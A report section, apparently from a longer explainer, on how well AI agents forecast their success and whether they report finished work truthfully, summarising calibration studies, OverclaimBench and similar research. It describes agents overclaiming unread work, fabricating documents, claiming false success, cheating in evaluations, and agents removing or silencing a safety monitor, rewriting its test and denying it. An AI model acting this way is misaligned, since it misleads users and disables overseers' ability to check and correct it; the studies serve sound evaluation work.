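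An operator with records of past outcomes can ask the agent to look for bugs before it forecasts, then use the records to recalibrate the forecast. A buyer without such records can ask for a forecast both before and after the work and use the lower one. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude.

Getting a second opinion from another company's model is less promising. When predicting before the work whether a task would succeed, all three models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

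### Sensible decisions based on bad forecasts

An agent may also act on its own forecasts, for example when deciding whether to mark an invoice as ready to pay or leave it for the clerk. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both the forecasts and the decisions.

In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before attempting it. The prompt warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Forecasts improved with capability among Anthropic's Claude models, but not among Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT models. The experiment switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a problem before forecasting the result. This makes the results less representative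 of agents that think before they answer.

Next, each model acted as a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each for one Python problem, and could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. After every accepted contract, the model was told whether its code had passed, and the whole history stayed in its context.

Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slight adjustments for two models released later. Each sequence had nine offers, each of which could be either kind, and they used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences once. Half of all offers were therefore solvable. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while a perfect forecaster would make 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 per sequence.

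GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, although it had not become any better at ranking problems. This is possible because a contractor that accepts everything makes no use of its ranking. Once it declines the offers it ranks lowest, even a modest ability to rank them increases its profit. But no model fully corrected its forecasts, and every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth offer.

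The models' decisions were sensible given their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues could reproduce nearly all of them by assuming that a model accepted whenever its forecast was above a cut-off, which could depend on the profit so far. With equal gains and losses, accepting is profitable on average whenever the chance of success exceeds 50%, but the models were risk-averse, so their cut-offs were somewhat higher. However, a model with a 70% cut-off that forecasts 80% on problems it solves half the time will accept them all and earn nothing on average, even though its reasoning about the bet is sound.

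Barkan and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the stated forecasts reflect what guides the models' decisions. The response format weakens this evidence, because the models had to write their forecast and then their decision on a single line, and they may have based the decision on the number they had just written.

Either way, if the invoice firm tells its agent to mark an invoice as ready to pay only when the agent is at least 90% sure, an overconfident agent can follow that instruction exactly and still approve many wrong invoices.

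### Asking the agent that is doing the work

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that the test was about the accuracy of their estimates, not about solving the tasks.

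Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success after finishing them than after their first tool call, although the experimenters had expected forecasts to improve as an agent got to know a task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so their ranking was best fairly early in the run and then got worse. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

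Confidence rose as the Claude Sonnet models worked, but it fell in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, where a separate instance watched the work and was told to look for confusion. A tester can't assume which way a forecast will drift without knowing which instance makes it and what question it answers.

Results are more encouraging for agents doing research on the web. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on obscure factual questions and difficult exam questions, giving them a search engine and a page reader. The agent working on each question stated its confidence at every step. The mean AUROC of these confidence reports was 0.85 at the end of a run, but no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way.

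This seems to be because agents often abandon one line of search and start another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, and the search at 55% led to the right man. The early confidence figures were for searches that had nothing to do with the final answer. Li and colleagues got better results by restarting runs that ended with low confidence than by interrupting runs whose confidence was low in the middle.

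Forecasts made at the end worked much better here than in programming, probably because an agent can compare a candidate answer with every clue in the question, whereas code has to pass tests that the agent can't see. Invoices fall somewhere in between, because the agent can see whether three documents agree but not that the warehouse sent half the goods back a day later. The 0.85 measures only how well the forecasts rank runs, not how well calibrated they are.

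### Easy tasks, late steps and real foresight

An agent can get a high AUROC just by telling easy tasks from hard ones (section 2). If it gives a forecast at every step, the step's position in the run can also raise the AUROC. A pooled AUROC, which compares all the forecasts with one another, mixes both effects with the agent's ability to tell whether the current attempt is going well.

Hathidara separates them by restricting which forecasts may be compared. The last column gives the results for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

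| AUROC | What it compares | What can raise it | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Difficulty, position, foresight | 0.74 |
| Between tasks | The average forecast for each task | Difficulty | 0.88 |
| Within a task | Attempts at the same task | Position, foresight | 0.65 |
| Depth-matched | Attempts at the same task, at the same step | Foresight | 0.63 |

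A step's position matters because failed attempts lasted much longer than successful ones. About one attempt in five succeeded, but only about one step in 18 belonged to a successful attempt. A rule that ignored the agent's forecasts and ranked earlier steps above later ones had a pooled AUROC of 0.82, compared with the agent's 0.74. In the first three steps, where position varies little, the same rule was no better than chance.

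Hathidara then trained the model on outcomes, using the Brier score after each attempt to reward every forecast the agent had made during it. Four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

Most of that improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Its mean forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The Brier score over all steps improved from 0.25 to about 0.05, but forecasting the same probability at every step, equal to the share of steps that belong to successful attempts, would also have scored about 0.05.

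The training improved the agent's earliest forecasts. At the first step, before the game had given any feedback, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not reliably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and its success rate stayed at about 20%. In a second game, TextWorld, it got better at comparing attempts in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole run, and a control experiment did not establish that the forecast reward had caused it.

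Recognising difficult tasks early would be enough for a firm that wants to send difficult invoices straight to a clerk, but it would help little in choosing between two attempts at the same invoice. The evidence also comes from one small model playing games. It shows that training can improve forecasts, but not that commercial agents have had such training.

### How much broken tasks could explain

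Faulty tests may explain some of the apparent overconfidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the source of the 100 tasks above. An automated pipeline with a final human check judged 27.4% of them broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 34.1% broken, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they could reject correct code and make a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

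If the sample had the same share of broken tasks, 30 of its 100 tasks were broken. These could explain at most 30 points of the gap, and only if the agents solved all 30 and the tests rejected every solution. A milder assumption is that the tests rejected every solution to the broken tasks, but the agents did as well on them as on the other 70. GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would then be 35 out of 70, or 50%.

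| Forecasts after the work | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Gap on the milder assumption | 23 points | 46 points | 22 points |
| Gap on the extreme assumption | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

At the extreme, broken tasks would account for nearly 80% of the gap for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55% for Gemini and almost 90% for Claude. A random sample could also contain a higher proportion of broken tasks than the full set. If it contained 38, which would not be very unusual, the gaps for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude could in principle disappear.

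But the extreme assumption is very unlikely to be true. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so unfinished work passes and agents look less overconfident than they are. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the pipeline. Leaving those tasks out lowers the ceiling from 30 points to about 25. Broken tasks don't always produce failures either. OpenAI reports that frontier models reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks, which would be impossible if 30% of those tasks rejected everything. Some of those passes may have come from copying, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

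Tasks wrongly marked as failed also make the ranking look worse, because they put good work among the failures. Under the extreme assumption, and if faults occur regardless of the forecast, the AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts after the work would correspond to a true value of about 0.65. Forecasts at that level would still be a poor guide to which results need checking.

The other programming experiments have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the set that Barkan and colleagues used for their multi-step test as increasingly contaminated, meaning that the tasks may have been in the models' training data. The contract experiment could be more exposed to faulty tests, because half of its offers were problems that every model had failed, and those would probably include most of the problems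 with faulty tests. Faulty tests don't justify forecasts that stayed above 50% through nine offers, though, because a model that keeps losing money should lower its forecasts whether the error is in its code or in the test.

### Evidence that broken tasks cannot explain away

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent does by typing commands, such as configuring a server or processing data. The models forecast their success before starting. On a set of 100 tasks, the forecasts were too high by an average of 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 22 and 38 points for two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B.

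Each model attempted every task 32 times. GLM-5.2 solved 92 of the 100 tasks at least once, so at most eight can have been impossible to pass. Those eight could explain at most 8 of the 13 points by which its forecasts exceeded its success rate, and a smaller share of the small models' errors. Tests that reject correct work only some of the time could explain a little more. On a harder set of tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew by 2 or 3 points. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88% success on one of the harder tasks, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

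When two models compete, their chances of winning must add up to 100%, so an average estimate above 50% shows overconfidence regardless of who wins. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, arranged 60 policy debates among ten models and asked each side privately for its chance of winning. The average estimate was 73% before either side had seen the other's case and 83% by the end. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average rose from 64% to 75%. Telling the models that their chance was exactly 50% lowered the opening average to 50%, but it rose to 57% during the debate.

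These were older models, and a debater's job is to argue that its side is right, so the sizes of these errors don't carry over to an agent doing paperwork. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average. But a faulty test cannot explain the result, and the models became more confident as they read the opposing arguments.

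### Newer models and office work

Little has been published on how well models released since mid-2026 forecast their own success. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) focused on time forecasts, using 222 tasks from programming, computer use and research. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated how long a task would take them, whereas people tend to underestimate. An agent that is overconfident about succeeding may therefore not be overconfident about its speed.

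No one appears to have published a test of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 like the one by Kaddour and colleagues, which compared agents' stated probabilities of success with whether they succeeded. None of these experiments involved bookkeeping.

The invoice firm therefore has good reason to expect forecasts that are too high, but it can't correct them by simply subtracting a published figure. If its agent were already well calibrated on its invoices, taking 20 points off every forecast would make the forecasts worse, and the firm's clerk would recheck many invoices that were already correct.

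## Whether agents report finished work truthfully

An agent's log records what it opened, ran and changed, so a truthful report on finished work only has to match the log and requires no prediction. Even so, agents that leave part of a job undone often fail to mention it.

### Overclaims, omissions and admissions

Suppose the invoice agent has to compare 400 invoices with their purchase orders, and its log shows that it opened only 388. If the agent reports that it compared all 400, that is an overclaim, a report of work that the log shows it did not do. If it lists 24 invoices for the clerk and doesn't mention the 12 it never opened, that is an omission, because it leaves out unfinished work without expressly claiming that everything was done. If it reports that 12 invoices would not open, that is an admission. Overclaims and omissions are both misleading reports. The misleading rate is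 the share of misleading reports among runs (single attempts at a task) that left work unfinished.

Admitting to some skipped work doesn't excuse a false claim about the rest. For example, an agent might be given 400 invoices to compare and leave 12 unopened. If it reports only 5 as unopened and says it compared the other 395, it has still made a false claim, because it never opened 7 of those.

An agent can make a factual error without overclaiming. If it opens an invoice, misreads $1,480 as $1,430 and reports a match, it did make the comparison it reported. Lying is harder to establish, because it means stating something one believes to be false in order to deceive, and a log shows what information the agent had but is not direct evidence of what it believed or intended. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searched for the dose of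 a drug, logged that it had found none and then gave the user a specific figure. The agent had already recorded that the search failed, so a lack of that information can't explain its answer, but the log alone doesn't show whether it aimed to deceive.

### Hard cases

An agent may open a file and read only part of it. Smyth and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to vet 240 mathematical proofs. It opened every file but saw only 57% of the lines, then reported that it had read all 240. The researchers did not count this as an overclaim, because an agent may legitimately review a file by searching for the relevant passages. A stricter tester could count it, since most people would take "I read the proof" to mean the whole proof. The invoice firm should decide whether such cases count as overclaims before testing. An agent that read only the first page has not compared the prices if freight charges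 appear on the second.

An agent's claim can be unsupported even when the test behind it passed. In a case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should now start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The agent had run the test it reported, so it did not overclaim in the narrow sense, as it would have if it had reported testing the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues still call the report unfaithful, their term for any false or unsupported claim about the agent's work, because a test with a stand-in does not show that the plugin works in the real program.

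In another of their cases, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done." It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the change request it was supposed to update was unchanged. This comes closer to an overclaim, because delivery was part of the job and the agent's log contained the wrong destination.

An agent that fails a task can still report the failure truthfully. Claude Opus 5 once told Smyth and colleagues that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs as the main gap. The work was poor, but the reader knows what remains to be done. A tester who scores only results would give the agent no credit for its honesty.

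### A test with hundreds of files

Smyth and colleagues call their test OverclaimBench. It consists of five review jobs, each ending in a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- the vetting of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- the planning of a software team's next work period from its backlog (519 files)

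The researchers planted one to four defects in each set, such as stored card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, the text-based programs in which developers normally use them. Four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three jobs involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. The prompts asked agents to state how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to lie. Every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, could hold all the files for a job, so lack of room cannot explain why those models left files unread.

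A file counted as touched if the agent or one of its subagents received at least one line that appeared in no other file. Seeing only the filename did not count. The researchers identified the untouched files from the log, so the judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not have to work out what the agent had done. It received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and classified each incomplete run as an overclaim, an omission or an admission. The judge classified every incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer each time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which doesn't affect the misleading rate.

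In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Of the 774 reports from those runs, 409 were overclaims, 213 were omissions and 152 were admissions, so 80.4% were misleading.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Overclaims | Omissions | Admissions | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
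| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

Grok-4.6 overclaimed in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it did not disclose the unfinished work in another 54. A tester who counted only overclaims would therefore rank it as the most honest of the twelve. Opus 5 had no such omissions, so its misleading reports were all explicit claims, which are easier to refute.

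A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling a file (having a program translate it) does not require reading it. Some overclaims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

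### What the unread files contained

Runs that ended in an overclaim missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. The false claims did not cause the misses. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't, so unread material explains most of the difference. (This link between reading and finding is also what makes planted errors useful to a buyer who has no log.)

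Runs that ended in an admission missed even more defects, 77%. But someone who reads an admission knows that defects may remain in the unread files, which they would have no reason to check after an overclaim.

Touching every file did not guarantee a sound review either. In the proof job, some agents restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. They also reported that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the models recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one they were given. An invoice agent could similarly report a regular supplier's usual price when the invoice shows a different one.

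### Delegation and the limits of the test

In the delegation experiment mentioned in section 1, six of the models did the five jobs 600 times with subagents and 600 times without. Delegation reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%. But the misleading rate rose from 81% to 94%.

Although the rate rose, users received fewer misleading reports (183, down from 276) because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Sonnet 5 was an exception, with 45 before and 48 after. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have been a different mix of jobs, which would change the rate even if no agent became less candid. Another possible reason is that the main agent passes on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents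 to users without verifying them."

The researchers gave the five jobs large, nested file sets and spread the evidence for defects over several files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming. They did not choose the jobs to represent ordinary work. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against it, although Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate. The 80.4% therefore applies to long, tedious reviews rather than to agents' reports in general. Models that recognise a test might also report differently in real work. But a monthly batch of 400 invoices is long and tedious too, so the invoice firm can't dismiss the result.

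### Broken tools and failed requests

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models, all released by late 2025, 200 tasks that were impossible to finish, unlike those in OverclaimBench. Each task had a broken file reader, an irrelevant file, a missing download tool or a document that did not exist. When the file reader was broken, the models gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of cases. The study counted a file as honest if it gave any hint that it was a placeholder.

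The wording of the task made a large difference. Many tasks demanded a strict answer format, such as one choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this demand for three of the worst-performing models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. An instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced it from 64–83% to 25–50%. If the invoice firm's form accepts only "match" or "mismatch", the agent has nowhere to record that a scan won't open. Adding a "could not check" option is an obvious precaution, though the experiment did not test it.

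Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked at tasks that agents had failed for any reason, mainly in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. A program checked whether each conversation left the database in the correct state. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures (35.6%), the agent claimed success in its final message, for example by telling the customer that a refund had gone through, which Advani calls false success. The agent acknowledged the problem in 753 failures, and the remaining 361 were unclear. The share of false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers.

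False success is not quite the same as overclaiming, because Advani identified it by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been cancelled". An agent might have cancelled a booking but failed the task because it got the refund wrong. Its message would then be true, though possibly incomplete.

False successes made up almost half the failures in the airline and retail conversations but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may claim less when someone else can see the outcome, but only one domain allowed this check, so other differences between the domains could explain the gap just as well.

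### Reports in real programming work

Yang and colleagues randomly drew 500 sessions between agents and real developers from a public collection. They took one work report from each session where they could, and compared every checkable claim with the agent's earlier actions. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (the 37.24% in section 1) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had two or more. Some claims could not be settled from the logs, so the true share may be higher. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, and their sessions may not resemble work inside companies.

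Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 false claims to find out what kinds agents make. In each case, a user had objected and the agent had then conceded.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place" when two of the page's controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean" after a check whose visible output did not rule out errors |
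| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Naming one component as the cause of silent audio without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one |

Some claims fall into more than one category. The shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so they probably understate the kinds of error that are hard to notice, such as a wrong explanation for a fix that happens to work.

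Sorting out one of these false claims took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. The minutes exclude the time users spent reading and thinking. About 40% of the users' messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions.

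A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to search 20,574 programming sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.58% of them involved an agent misreporting its own work. That percentage is a share of objections, not of sessions. It also isn't independent support for the figures of Yang and colleagues, who took their 339 claims from these episodes.

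Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of user messages over that period, so misreporting may have become rarer too. The growth in its share was not statistically significant within either command-line or editor-based sessions alone. Part of the growth may have come from the increasing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting was a more common complaint.

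### Can another model check the reports?

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the agent's earlier actions and guidance based on the four categories, then asks it to judge each claim and give evidence. As a baseline, they asked the same model only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| On 2,356 claims from 409 reports | FaithDetector | Simple question |
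|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms, and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector did much better than the simple question, but still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. The same researchers designed the checker and produced the answer key, so both may contain the same mistakes. The checker also needs the agent's log, which many buyers will not have.

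Advani got far worse results when five models read customer-service conversations and judged whether the agent had completed the task. The models' best AUROC for separating false from real successes was 0.64, and giving them the full task specification did not help. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, but it needed labelled examples and lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail conversations.

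The judges in Advani's study were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had to judge the whole task at once. FaithDetector uses a newer model and checks each claim against the log. Either difference could explain its better result. An operator who wants to use a model as a checker should first test it on reports with known faults.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Setting | What counts as a bad report | Out of | Share |
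|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews | Overclaim or omission | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| File reviews | Overclaim or omission | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Broken file reader | Problem not mentioned | Tasks nobody could complete | 62.5% |
| Customer service | Success claimed after failure | 1,730 failed conversations | 35.6% |
| Customer service | Success claimed after failure | All 9,876 conversations | 6.2% |
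| Real programming | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
| Real programming | Misreport that a user objected to | 16,118 objections | 22.6% |

The customer-service rate is either 35.6% or 6.2%, depending on whether successful conversations are counted. Rates also depend on whether a study counts claims or reports. FaithDetector's published scores imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful, but more than a third of the reports contained an unfaithful claim because a typical report makes several claims. The studies also use different definitions. The plugin report would count as unfaithful in the programming study but would pass OverclaimBench's rule, which only checks whether the agent opened the files it claims to have read. To report truthfully, an agent with a broken tool has to mention one conspicuous problem, while an agent with 519 documents has to keep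 track of what it skipped.

A manager who receives a clean report, meaning one that admits no gap, also needs to know what share of clean reports are misleading. Suppose the invoice agent works through 100 trial batches and finishes 80. Of the 20 unfinished batches, it admits the gap in 8 and gives a misleading report on 12. The misleading rate for unfinished batches is 60%, and 12% of all its reports are misleading. The manager sees 92 clean reports, of which 12, or 13%, are misleading. In OverclaimBench, the corresponding share was 63% (622 of 988). An agent can lower this share by finishing more of its work, even if it becomes no more candid about the rest.

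### Training that rewards the look of success

The most common explanation for false completion claims, given in section 1, is that admitting to partial work may score lower in training than claiming to have finished. This can happen when the grader (the program, model or person that scores an agent's attempts) relies on the final report and cannot tell whether the work was done.

Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation that does not require a grader to penalise honesty. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always finished them, doing the work and saying it was done earned the same reward every time. Training could not separate the two, and the difference would appear only when the work became tedious. A better grader would address a penalty on honesty, but it would make little difference if the tasks were too easy, unless training also included harder ones. Both explanations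 could be true, and OverclaimBench cannot distinguish between them.

Experimental evidence suggests that training can reward models for appearing correct or successful. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a judge model rose, but its accuracy did not. Neither result concerns agents reporting on their own work.

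According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to false claims by its o3 model (section 1) by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never hid that a document did not exist, but it failed to mention a missing download tool in 72.5% of cases. The newer GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The training may have worked on tasks like those it used without carrying over to long, feasible ones. This is only a plausible interpretation, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare these models with versions that did not receive the training.

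Guo and colleagues propose that agents also treat error messages as minor glitches because the task includes no instruction to stop. This fits their finding that explicitly telling agents to report problems cut concealment by at least half for two of the three models and by 40% for the third. An operator can therefore reduce misleading reports with such an instruction, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

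To test the grader explanation directly, one could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with one grader seeing only the final report and the other checking it against the log. None of these researchers ran that test. Yang and colleagues suggest that graders should score the report separately from the task and mark down excessive hedging as well as false claims. Without a penalty for hedging, an agent could avoid every false claim by reporting less. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect checker may learn to fool it.

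## Questions about conduct and likely behaviour

The finance manager can check the agent's answer to "Did you change any supplier's bank details?" against the change history. Checking its answer to "Would you change them if a supplier asked you to by email?" requires a real or staged email (section 1). Its answer to "Are you careful with sensitive data?" may be impossible to check, because no particular event would make it true or false.

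### Asking models whether they cheated

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has asked models about rules they had broken. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers tests in which a model has to hack through a simulated computer environment to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke a task's rules about what it could attack and how, or left the task's scope to take a shortcut. For example, some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the computer they were running on, though no one had prompted them to cheat.

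Another language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some attempts, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not reliably acknowledge their attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than 50% of the time. Sometimes a model admitted the action but described it as allowed, which AISI says may be a genuine misunderstanding.

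A log can show what an agent did, but whether that broke a rule may depend on how one reads the rule. Suppose the invoice agent enters a $14,000 invoice as two items of $7,000 and sends neither to a manager. If the manager asks whether it followed the approval rule, it may say yes, because no item exceeded $10,000. A better question would be which invoices above $10,000 it marked as ready to pay, and who approved each one. A false answer would conflict with the paperwork on any reading of the rule.

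The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. They often did not mention their cheating there, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, which was evidence of the attempt regardless of what the model said about it.

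The percentage covers only attempts to cheat, so it does not measure how often a model would confess to cheating it had not attempted. An operator should ask the same question after clean runs too, because an agent that always says yes would look perfectly honest if it were asked only after runs in which it tried to cheat.

### An agent that denied removing a monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The monitor was meant to detect misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the version for outside developers, which reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation.

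Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it loosened this requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents took that as permission to drop the monitor, and their change removed it. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

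Astra reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra answered, in part, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it" (The News International, *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*). OpenAI's report said that the agent had "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor" (quoted in The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

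The word "enabled" makes the denial narrower than the question, since it leaves open whether the agent removed a monitor it regarded as switched off. The user could cover that case by asking whether the monitor is running now and which change last affected it, but should also check the code's version history. Running the tests would not have helped, because the agents had rewritten the relevant test to pass only if the monitor was gone.

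OpenAI disclosed a second case in which the agent's report was misleading but contained no known false statement. A researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to collect employee feedback from Slack, a workplace messaging service, without posting anything there. The agent eventually treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the monitor's automatic alerts, and its subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them, and the agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent. Questioning the agent could have revealed the problem only if the researcher had asked about the alerts.

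Neither case shows how often agents tell the truth about such changes when asked, and OpenAI's account does not give a rate. The cause is also unknown. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to run paired tests, restart agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal activations. It wants to find out whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it.

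### Confessions

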